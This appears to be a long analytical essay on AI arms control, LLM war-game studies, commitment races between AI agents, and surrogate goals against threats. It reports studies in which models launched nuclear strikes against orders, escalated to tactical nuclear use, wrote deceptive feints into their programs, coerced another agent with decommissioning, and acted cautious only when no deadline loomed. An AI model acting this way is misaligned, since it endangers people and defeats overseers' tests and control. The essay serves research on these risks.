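Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. It objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and negotiators dropped both overnight. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted a treaty softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. A group of government experts will report back in 2028, and nobody has decided whether the resulting instrument will be binding.

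Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, though she accepted that it could be viewed less favourably. Activists quoted in Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) thought that states had merely put the problem off for two years. The activists seem closer to the truth because, although states have agreed to work on an instrument, which is more than they had agreed before, Russia and the United States can each still veto its contents and its legal status.

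Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as a group of states did for cluster munitions in the "Oslo Process", which led to a ban in 2008. Rauf thinks that a similar effort depends on how the next two years go. A treaty among willing states might protect many civilians, since it could discourage production of the weapons and stigmatize them. It would do much less to prevent escalation. If neither Russia nor the United States joined, their systems could still react to each other and escalate a conflict.

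### Talks about military AI more broadly

Decision-support systems fall largely outside the weapons talks because they advise people rather than attack targets. States have discussed them at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a statement at the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the closing agreement. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign.

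The agreement, *Pathways to Action*, drew on the work of an expert commission. The commission wanted people to remain responsible for military AI systems from design to use in the field, and it wanted states to bar AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike. It also called for a permanent international dialogue on military AI. Participants could discuss how opposing systems behave, but for now most of the countries that own the more advanced systems would be absent.

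Escalation got more attention in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, when UN members and outside groups held the first UN meeting on military AI in general. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and so make unintended escalation more likely. They considered remedies ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. The United States did not attend, Russia opposed any binding measure, and participants agreed only that more talks would be useful.

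Those talks may at least have a place at the UN. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats the UN discussions as a new forum for norms on military AI, and in October the UN announced a further initiative on the subject (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). The division of labour is awkward because the forum where people discuss escalation cannot make law, while the one with an established way of making law has a narrow subject.

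### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

Governments have been readier to make promises about nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that promotes such agreements. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, lists the main statements:

- In 2022 France, the UK and the United States said that they would keep people in control of all actions critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons.
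- In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use them.
- In 2026 Russia told other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. The United States said that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a nuclear attack by itself. Few other questions about military AI have produced this much agreement among rivals. But Kimball points out that the nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how each would apply the principle. The American commitment has also been uneven. A 2023 draft of the US declaration on responsible military AI included human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version left it out.

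The promises cover only nuclear decisions, the last step of an escalation. A president could personally make every one of those decisions and still depend on warnings and options that AI had produced. Before the president decided anything, conventional systems on both sides might have escalated the crisis until a nuclear decision seemed necessary.

Conventional and nuclear systems may also become hard to separate. The Pentagon plans to connect its nuclear and conventional command networks. The United States might then mistake a rival's cyberattack on a conventional network for an attempt to disable its nuclear arsenal, and respond accordingly. AI could also increase the risk of escalation if it helped one country track another's missile launchers and submarines. The tracked country might fear losing its weapons in a first strike and use them early. In both cases a person would still give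 the order to launch, so the state would not break its promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

### Hotlines, rules at sea and firebreaks

Older agreements come closer to addressing the problem in the strait. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct teletype link, or hotline, the following year. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the US aircraft flying towards the ship were going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

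Hotlines are only as fast as the people using them, so one might help leaders end a clash between automated systems after an hour but would be useless in the first ten seconds. The systems could in principle have their own link, which one side's software could use to send a message that, for example, its boats were moving only to get a better view. The other side would then need a reason to believe the message, which is a difficult problem of credible commitment.

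The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea depended less on trust. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and some ships had collided. The agreement required ships to stay clear of the other side's formations and signal their intentions when they manoeuvred nearby. It also banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side had or what weapons they carried.

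Rules like those of 1972 have a practical advantage for AI, because states might be able to check compliance without examining the software. Each navy could watch whether the other's drone boats kept their distance, whatever software was steering them. When states limit weapons themselves, they need a way to check what the other side has. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons it emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers can't yet examine a neural network and establish, to the satisfaction of experts on both sides, what it will do.

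Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, proposed an agreement of this kind for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It is one of several confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation without limiting the number of weapons. Others include keeping autonomous vehicles out of certain areas and marking them so that the other side can recognise them.

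A copy of the 1972 rules might not work as well for AI systems. Human captains knew roughly what would alarm another captain, and they could explain themselves afterwards. Engineers would have to turn "do not simulate an attack" into something a program can measure, and a rival might then send its boats to within a metre of the limit. The Soviet and American navies also both wanted an agreement, and today's rivals may not. Still, the 1972 rules are probably the most promising model for systems that meet in the open, because a state can sign such an agreement without giving up a weapon or revealing any code.

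Recent proposals address the systems behind the weapons by adding "firebreaks", automatic barriers in a command network that block any action leading towards nuclear use or escalation until a person approves it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority and would not let AI choose nuclear targets. He also suggests that the nuclear powers hold technical talks about such barriers, along with regular reports from their military officials and independent audits.

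Firebreaks resemble the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, but a trading halt stops buyers and sellers together. A country that pauses its own missile defences may lose them if the attack is real, so commanders will be tempted to set a high threshold for the pause or switch the firebreak off in a crisis. States have a stronger incentive to use firebreaks for nuclear launches, because no government wants to start a nuclear war over a software error, whatever its rivals do. Each state could therefore install nuclear firebreaks by itself. For fast conventional systems, both sides would probably have to agree on the pause.

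### War games played by language models

Researchers have also run simulations with language models in command. In the best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), copies of one model ran eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, including trade deals, messages, cyberattacks, invasions and nuclear strikes, and a separate language model described the consequences. One scenario began at peace, another with an invasion and a third with a cyberattack.

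The team scored each action by severity. All five models escalated, but they chose peaceful actions more often, and nuclear strikes were rare. Some escalations were sudden and hard to predict. The most extreme behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, so this training may make a considerable difference. All five models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

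In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a simulation that more closely resembled a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

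At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options for giving ground. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, which made an action more severe than the model had chosen. The opponent saw the result but not the intention, which is much like the misreading in the strait. Accidents happened in most of the games, and in two of them an accident turned an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

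The finding about GPT-5.2 is probably the most useful one for anyone who has to test such a system. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no time limit, and it lost. When it knew the game would end at a certain turn, it became far more aggressive and won most of the time. A military that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was cautious.

Critics have good reasons to doubt that these games reveal much about real wars. The models were trained on a great deal of fiction and strategic theory in which crises escalate, and they may be following that pattern. Striking a simulated city kills no one, and in a game with a winner, a nuclear strike just before the deadline can be a sensible move. Giving a model many nuclear options may also make it more likely to use one. Twenty-one games are too few to compare the models with much confidence. Payne is concerned about models that advise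 people who are short of time, and he doesn't expect any government to hand its nuclear codes to a chatbot.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how teams drawn from 214 national security experts, and language models simulating such teams, responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed about what to do, but the models' choices depended on which model was used and on whether it decided directly or first wrote out a discussion among the team. The players' described personalities had little effect on the models' choices, even when every player was described as a strict pacifist. So a language model's advice can look reasonable on average but be unreliable in a particular case.

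*Nuclear Deployed* (2025), by Rongwu Xu and colleagues, tested 12 models in 14,400 simulations. Some models launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this, as Fujimoto and Benz note. But each simulation put a single AI agent under pressure, so the study measured that agent's restraint, not what happens when two agents face each other.

The agents in the games by Rivera's team and by Payne do interact, but they take turns writing paragraphs, at the pace of diplomacy. None of these experiments gives two opposed systems ambiguous sensor readings and a few seconds to respond, and none tests whether a firebreak or an automated hotline would reduce escalation. An experimenter could use such tests to estimate a and b for different models, find pairs of models for which the product of a and b exceeds 1, and see which changes bring it back below 1. The tests would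 not require secret data or a government's permission, but the results would only partly apply to real military software.

### Many people, few decisions

Military AI as a whole is a crowded field. Diplomats from more than 120 countries spent a week in November discussing autonomous weapons, and campaigners, the ICRC, the Pope and the UN secretary-general pressed them for binding rules. Strategists have studied escalation between people since the early Cold War. The armed forces presumably do classified work too, but outsiders can't judge how much.

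Arms control is still a weak check on escalation between military AI systems. Several bodies have a mandate to discuss military AI, but no authority can step in when two countries' systems begin to escalate. The UN Security Council has legal power over threats to peace, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto its decisions. No institution can order a major military power to slow down its missile defences in the way that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority can order a cement company to sell a plant.

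In arms control, proof of intent matters less than whether states consent to the rules. A court can judge an attack under the law of war without showing that the two sides agreed on anything. It will consider whether the target was lawful and whether the harm to civilians was excessive, but an attack can pass both tests and still lead to escalation. New rules on escalation would bind only the states that accepted them, and the states with the most advanced systems have been the least willing to do so.

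Researchers, mostly in small academic teams, have begun to study how military AI systems escalate conflicts. Rivera's co-authors, based at Georgia Tech, Stanford and Northeastern, included AI safety researchers and Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution. AI safety has therefore contributed more here than it has to the economics of pricing agents. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory but write in a personal capacity, want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control. They argue that diplomats face technical problems that nobody has properly defined, let alone solved. This is a convincing argument for collaboration but a less convincing one for leadership, since the talks in Geneva did not fail for lack of technical advice.

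Arms control has hardly influenced how developers build military AI, though national policy has had some effect. The US directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, required tests in realistic conditions against opponents that adapt. This requirement comes closer to testing interaction than anything in the international texts, but the testers still have to guess how a rival's software behaves. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove bureaucratic barriers to the use of AI, so it isn't clear how much such tests will matter.

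The companies that supply the models may have more influence. According to Hiebert, American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in their operations in Iran, OpenAI has an agreement with the Pentagon, and xAI provides its Grok model. These companies could test how their models respond to an opponent's ambiguous moves before any commander relies on the models' advice. They could also refuse certain uses, as Anthropic did with fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI within a day.

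The weight w on all this diplomatic work is probably much nearer 0.01 than 0.5 for machine-speed escalation between opposed systems. It should be higher for human control of nuclear launches, where governments at least share a principle. A low w does not by itself make the next dollar of alignment funding valuable, because solvability is also low wherever progress depends on Moscow and Washington. Another grant to the treaty campaign would add to a large effort that has already persuaded most countries but has stalled with the few that matter most for escalation. Experiments with opposed systems, designs for firebreaks and draft rules for encounters between drones look like better uses of the money. Researchers can start on them without anyone's consent, and governments could adopt the results quickly after a frightening incident, much as Washington and Moscow set up their hotline the year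 after the Cuban missile crisis.

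## Why can binding commitments between AI systems cause conflict, and who works on their design?

Even if drone boats could signal that they were moving only to get a better view, the other side would need a reason to believe the signal. Software may be able to give them one where people can't, because others can sometimes read a program and work out what it will do. The same openness would let a program make a convincing threat, or commit irreversibly to a demand that its opponent will never accept. Economists and strategists have studied commitments between people since the 1950s, but far fewer researchers have asked which commitments an AI agent should make for its principal.

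### Why bargaining fails

War destroys things that both sides want, so both should usually prefer some deal to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to reach such a deal. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Each expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 from a war, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40.

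States may fail to reach the deal because they have private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose the first state might have a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80%. With the weapon it expects 64 from a war, and without it 40. The second state could offer 64, which would prevent a war in either case but leave it with 36. If it offers 40, it keeps 60 when there is no weapon, but when there is one, the first state rejects the offer and the second expects 16 from the war. If the second state puts the chance of a weapon at one in four, the low offer is worth 49 on average, so it makes that offer and risks a war. The first state could announce that it has the weapon, but a state without one would say the same.

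A deal can also fail because nobody can enforce it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how this can cause a war even when both sides have all the relevant information. A state that is growing stronger might promise not to exploit its future strength, and its rival might accept if the promise were reliable. But nothing will stop the state from breaking its promise once it is stronger, so the rival may attack before that happens. Powell traced several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. He also noted that private information explains long civil wars poorly, since each side usually knows the other's strength after a few years of fighting.

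AI agents could in principle ease both problems. An agent might prove one fact about itself without revealing the rest, or bind itself to a promise that its owner could not later break.

### How a program can keep its word

Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. It is credible if others believe it. For example, an AI system could commit to erasing a secret, which people can't reliably forget. An owner could also send an agent with fixed instructions and let the other side inspect them.

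The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of what this could achieve. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

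In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game by having each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

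The condition in the program is essential. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that an unconditional commitment is not enough to overcome the dilemma. A player who promised to cooperate unconditionally would get nothing from an opponent who took advantage of the promise.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile, because one extra space in the code would make two otherwise identical programs defect. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise does whatever its opponent would do against it. The small chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate once they can prove the opponent will too.

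Language models can already play these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to read 239 strategies written by people and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a cooperative opponent. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time. In another experiment, agents based on the Kimi K2 model wrote programs that read each other's code. Some agents were told to deceive when it helped. These agents wrote feints into their programs but did not score much higher than their opponents. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that learning agents received higher rewards when they could choose to commit to the plans they proposed.

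Real agents are harder to read than these short programs. A company can show its agent's instructions to a rival, but the model may not follow them, or the company might run a different agent. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) modelled agents that see each other only partly and found that cooperation rose with transparency.

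An agent's promise alone is much less reliable than a binding commitment. In the nuclear crises that Payne simulated, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. In 70% of cases at middle levels, it went further than it had announced. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is about a more ordinary failure, in which agents promise what they cannot deliver.

### How early commitments clash

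Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. When two players divide 100 and get nothing if they disagree, these outcomes include splits of 50–50, 60–40 and 90–10. Programs can therefore enforce a deal, but the players still have to settle on one, and each has a reason to commit early to the deal it prefers.

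In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in the demand before discovering that the other has too. Suppose this happens 30% of the time and leaves both with nothing, while the rest of the time they divide the whole resource. They would average 70% of the resource between them, or 35% each, compared with 50% each from an even split.

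Would sensible agents clash that often? Suppose that an agent that waits will take the remaining 40 if the other has locked in, and that two agents that wait will split the resource evenly. If the other agent locks in with probability q, then on average

locking in earns 60 × (1 − q)

waiting earns 40 × q + 50 × (1 − q)

An agent does better by locking in only if the other agent locks in less than 20% of the time. If each locks in exactly 20% of the time, neither can gain by doing so more or less often, and they clash in only 4% of cases. Larger demands make clashes more likely, because an agent that stands to gain more will take a greater risk.

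| Demand | Each agent locks in | Both lock in | Average for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

For a demand of 60, then, two agents that choose independently and judge each other correctly would clash less than 30% of the time. The rate could still reach 30% if both overestimated how often the other would wait, or if both ran on the same model and reached the same conclusion at the same moment.

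Current models don't seem to make especially high demands when bargaining. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games, including one in which players divide a sum by each demanding a share. When models played each other, their average demands were between 32% and 51% of the sum, so the demands of typical pairs would rarely add up to much more than the total. However, these averages can include occasional extreme demands, and a company may well tune its agent to bargain harder.

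Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about risks from advanced AI, called the pressure to commit early a "commitment race" (*The "Commitment Races" problem*, 2019). He compared it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers drive towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. The race is dangerous mainly because it rewards an agent for committing before it has thought carefully. It also discourages an agent from learning about its opponent. If the agent learns that its opponent has locked in a demand for 60, it can only take 40 or get nothing, so it may prefer to commit without looking.

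Kokotajlo also pointed out that agents can clash over what is fair even when neither is greedy. Suppose two agents divide 100 hours on a supercomputer. Agent A can use all 100, but B can use only 50. A rule from the mathematician John Nash maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each agent 50 hours. A rule from Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could use, so A gets about 67 hours and B about 33. If A insists on the second rule and B on Nash's, they demand about 117 hours between them. If each also has a fixed policy of punishing demands it considers unfair, they may end up in a fight that neither designer wanted.

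### Could smarter agents avoid the race?

An agent can discourage early commitments by refusing some unfair demands at random. If it considers an even split fair, it could accept a demand for 60 out of 100 slightly less than five times in six. The other agent would then average just under 50 and gain nothing by committing early. In the supercomputer case, B could accept A's demand for 67 hours slightly less than three-quarters of the time, so an honest disagreement about fairness would ruin about a quarter of their deals instead of all of them.

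Random refusal is a good policy, but it deters only opponents that know about it before they commit. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an essay about artificial superintelligence, began as a confident dismissal of the problem. It then acknowledges a potentially fatal flaw in its argument and makes a narrower claim, that its proposed solution could keep a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster. A similarly limited claim seems about right for random refusal.

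Another idea is to let agents withdraw their demands when they discover a clash. But according to the Center's agenda, an agent may prefer a demand that it cannot withdraw, because an opponent can safely demand more if it knows the agent will back down.

### Which fields already design commitments?

Contract law has long dealt with binding promises, and it largely avoids the 60/60 problem. A contract takes effect only when both sides accept it, whereas each agent in the example locks in its demand alone. Courts also refuse to enforce promises obtained by threats of violence. They often order a party that breaks a contract to pay money instead of doing what it promised, so it can escape a promise that has become absurd. These rules depend on a court being able to identify the parties, find out what they agreed and make someone pay.

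*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) begins to adapt contracts to LLM agents. The agents negotiate and sign their own terms, which gives an outside authority a record of what they agreed to. The agents performed poorly in asymmetric settings, which is a concern because real bargainers are rarely equal.

Treaty verification shows how parties that don't trust each other can check whether a promise is being kept. But inspectors don't yet have a tool for checking a neural network, and they would have little time to catch a breach. A country usually takes months or years to build a banned missile, whereas after an inspection ends, an engineer could change an agent's instructions in seconds.

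Deterrence theory comes closest to the problem of conflicting commitments. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling explained how a bargainer can gain by giving up options, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. He also saw that two bargainers could commit themselves to conflicting positions that neither could leave. But strategists have mostly assumed that a human leader makes the final decision and may hesitate. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system (often called Dead Hand) was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were dead or unable to act. Hammond and colleagues use it to show the danger of such certainty, because there would have been little chance to stop the system once it was triggered. AI agents could let many more people than a superpower's leaders make threats of that kind.

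Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules under which self-interested people do best by being honest. In one kind of auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. This work could help when agents have information that others lack, but it usually assumes a designer who can set the rules and make everyone follow them. Two agents from rival companies or countries may have no such designer, and may disagree about whose rules to use.

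Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and can enforce an agreement without a court. Two parties can deposit money, read the code and rely on it to pay out when a condition is met. The program must be able to detect that condition, and it will execute mistakes in the code as well as the intended terms. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain and took about $50 million in cryptocurrency. Recovering the money required most users to agree to rewrite the blockchain's record. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that cryptographic commitments bring new security risks, and that letting agents simulate each other can make new threats possible.

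The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is combining several of these approaches in a £49.8 million effort to build tools that let AI agents deal with one another securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) proposes using cryptography and secure hardware so that agents can make contracts without intermediaries. A lender's agent could prove, for example, that it had deleted an applicant's financial history after making its decision. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million and sought tools including negotiation engines and contracting languages. ARIA also expects to open an "Arena" in early 2027, with an initial prize pool of £8 million, where agents will negotiate while other agents try to make them break their security rules.

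ARIA assumes that researchers can make progress on coordination separately from work on the agents' intelligence and alignment. Agents in the Arena will earn points for completing their own tasks and respecting their own security policies. This scoring could penalise an agent that loses a deal by demanding too much, but only if ARIA includes contests in which agents have an incentive to commit early. In February 2026 ARIA removed "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar of its research agenda, though an appendix still covers the subject. The programme will therefore probably do more to make commitments credible than to establish which commitments are wise. That would help agents make threats as well as cooperate. Hammond and colleagues note that ransomware would work better if victims could be sure of getting their data back after paying.

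### Is there really a gap?

Economists have a strong claim to have covered this problem already. In 1953 Nash analysed a game in which two players state demands and get nothing if those demands exceed the total, which is essentially the 60/60 example. In 1982 Vincent Crawford modelled bargainers who try to commit themselves at the same time, and showed that they can end up deadlocked even if they are rational. Fearon, Powell and many others then applied bargaining theory to war. This mathematics doesn't require human players, so another general paper on why commitments clash would add little.

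Much of this work starts from the difficulty of making people keep their promises, so its main practical aim has been to strengthen commitments. AI agents might have the opposite problem, because they could bind themselves too easily, too early and with no one able to intervene. Developers who want to avoid this can learn much from Schelling and Crawford, but they still have to decide what the agent may do.

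Hammond and colleagues recommend specifying which kinds of commitments AI systems may make, and in which areas. A cautious rule would let agents sign agreements that need the other side's consent, but require a person's approval for any threat or demand that the agents could not withdraw. If only one company adopted this rule, it might do worse as a result. In the 60/60 game, an agent that always waits gets only 40 against one that always locks in.

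The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for one. It is particularly interested in commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave every party better off. The tests would begin with chat conversations and move on to negotiations between agents. The Center acknowledges that training based on the results could make models put off useful commitments for too long.

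Agents would also need a way to check one another's commitments before they become binding. They could publish their intended commitments and wait for a fixed period before any took effect, which would expose two demands for 60 while there was still time to change them. But an agent might use the period to demand more from an opponent that looked ready to give way, and the race to commit could move to the last second. Researchers could test different waiting periods with existing models at little cost. Hammond and colleagues suggest the simpler step of giving each agent a unique identifier, so that agents can build reputations and need fewer binding commitments.

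Even careful agents can clash if their developers gave them different ideas of a fair deal. In an older overview of its work, the Center on Long-Term Risk described an experiment with the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. A learning method that produced cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma often failed in this game when the two agents had trained separately, as rival companies' agents would. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one outcome that looks like cooperation, but this game has two, and each agent may hold out for the one it prefers. A model that passes a test based on the Prisoner's Dilemma could still be bad at bargaining.

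The Center suggests that developers agree on bargaining standards in advance. Their agents might first agree on an explicit model of the dispute, including what each side wants and what happens if talks fail, and then divide the gains using a formula the developers had chosen. The developers would have to negotiate over the formula, because some would expect to do better under Nash's rule and others under a different one. Competition authorities might also object if rival companies agreed on how their agents split the gains from trade. A public standards body would probably be a better place for this work than a private meeting of AI companies.

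The weight w on outside work is therefore probably 0.5 or higher for the theory of bargaining failure. It is also substantial, and rising, for tools that make commitments credible, where ARIA's budget is large for such a small field. It is probably closer to 0.01 for rules about which commitments AI agents should make and for tests of whether they follow those rules. Alignment funders would get more from experiments with agents trained by different developers than from further proofs that agents can cooperate when they read each other's code.

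## Can AI systems be designed so that threats against them do less harm?

Tools that make an AI agent's promises credible also make its threats credible. Designers can respond by making their own agent a less attractive target, an approach that lawyers, governments and strategists have long thought about. They can also try to limit the damage when somebody carries out a threat. AI designers have an unusual way to do that, because they decide what the agent cares about, but only a few researchers have worked on it.

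### What counts as a threat

A party makes a threat when it says it will do something that harms both itself and another party unless the other gives it what it wants. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative adverts about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. She has no other use for the adverts, so if Bob refuses and she carries out the threat, both end up worse off than if she had said nothing.

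A warning differs from a threat because the speaker would act anyway. A supplier that says it will sell its stock to someone else unless Bob pays by Friday is telling him something useful. A penalty, such as a late fee, is fair if both sides accepted it in advance or if it makes up for a loss.

It is not always clear what counts as a threat, or which threats are acceptable. A strike costs workers their wages and hurts the employer, yet most people think that workers may threaten one. In *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, an AI model in a simulated office needs work from another agent, Atlas, which always politely declines. Atlas faces decommissioning if the work isn't done. If the model tells Atlas this, it might be making a threat or passing on a fact, depending on whether the model has any say in the decommissioning. An agent that treated every late fee, lawsuit and piece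 of bad news as extortion would be a poor business partner, so a designer needs a workable definition of a threat before writing any rule about threats.

### What law, ransom policy and deterrence theory offer

The law already defines some kinds of threat. In England and Wales, the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain or to cause someone a loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that there are reasonable grounds for it and that menaces are a proper way to back it up. American contract law lets people escape some bargains made under duress. For deals on unfair terms, one test in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of that law, is whether the threatened act would hurt the victim without significantly benefiting the person threatening it. This test is close to the definition above, and a designer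 could use it as a first draft of what an agent should treat as a threat.

Legal protection depends on finding the threatener and bringing it to court. The English offence also depends on what a person believed, so it fits poorly when an agent devises a threat without its owner's knowledge. The law offers very little protection between states, or between AI systems strong enough to ignore a court.

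Ransom policy addresses how victims should respond to threats, which the law of blackmail leaves open. The US government has long refused to make concessions to hostage-takers, while some European governments have reportedly paid. The evidence on whether refusal deters kidnapping is mixed. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler estimated in 2016 that terrorists' successes in negotiations had led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. In 2017 New America, a think tank, found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens kidnapped. It also found that jihadist groups had freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union but only 25% of their American ones. Refusal therefore seems to do serious harm to people already in captivity, while its benefit to everyone else is much less certain.

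Ransomware shows a similar pattern. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with the gangs, reported that 85% of the victims it dealt with paid in early 2019 and about 25% in late 2024. Total payments fell by roughly a third in 2024, according to the data firm Chainalysis, but the gangs' websites listed more victims that year than ever. North Carolina and Florida forbid public bodies to pay, and the UK said in 2025 that it would forbid public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to pay. With so few bans, it is hard to tell whether they prevent attacks or move them elsewhere.

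A policy of refusal works only if threateners know about it, believe it and would rather give up than carry out a threat as a warning to others. An AI agent could be better than a kidnapped person's family at making its policy known and believed, since it can publish its instructions and won't give in out of fear. Designers can also take more ordinary precautions, such as keeping backups, which reduce the harm from a ransomware attack whatever the attacker believes. Requiring a person's approval before an agent can move money makes the agent less worth threatening. Italy has frozen the assets of kidnapped people's families since 1991 for much the same reason.

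Deterrence theory explains when threats succeed. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that coercion requires the power to hurt. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents, defining coercion as changing a target's incentives by threatening and imposing costs. An agent can be coerced without feeling pain, because it depends on tools, tasks and performance scores that others may be able to take away. The political scientist Todd Sechser has argued that strong states' threats often fail because the target expects giving in to invite further demands. An agent that deals with the same counterparts every day also has this reason to refuse.

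Most of this theory is about making threats believable or unnecessary. Less of it is about limiting the damage once a threat has failed, because a state can't choose what its enemy will aim at.

### How a surrogate goal works

With an AI agent, the designer may have that choice. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that costs the principal nothing if somebody damages it, and its purpose is to draw threats away from what the principal values. An older overview by the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann first developed the idea, uses the example of a harmless button that the agent tries to stop anyone pressing. The method has five steps:

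1. The principal picks a harmless event, such as someone pressing the button.
2. It makes its agent care about the button, so that the agent gives in to "or I'll press it" exactly as often as it would have given in to the real threat.
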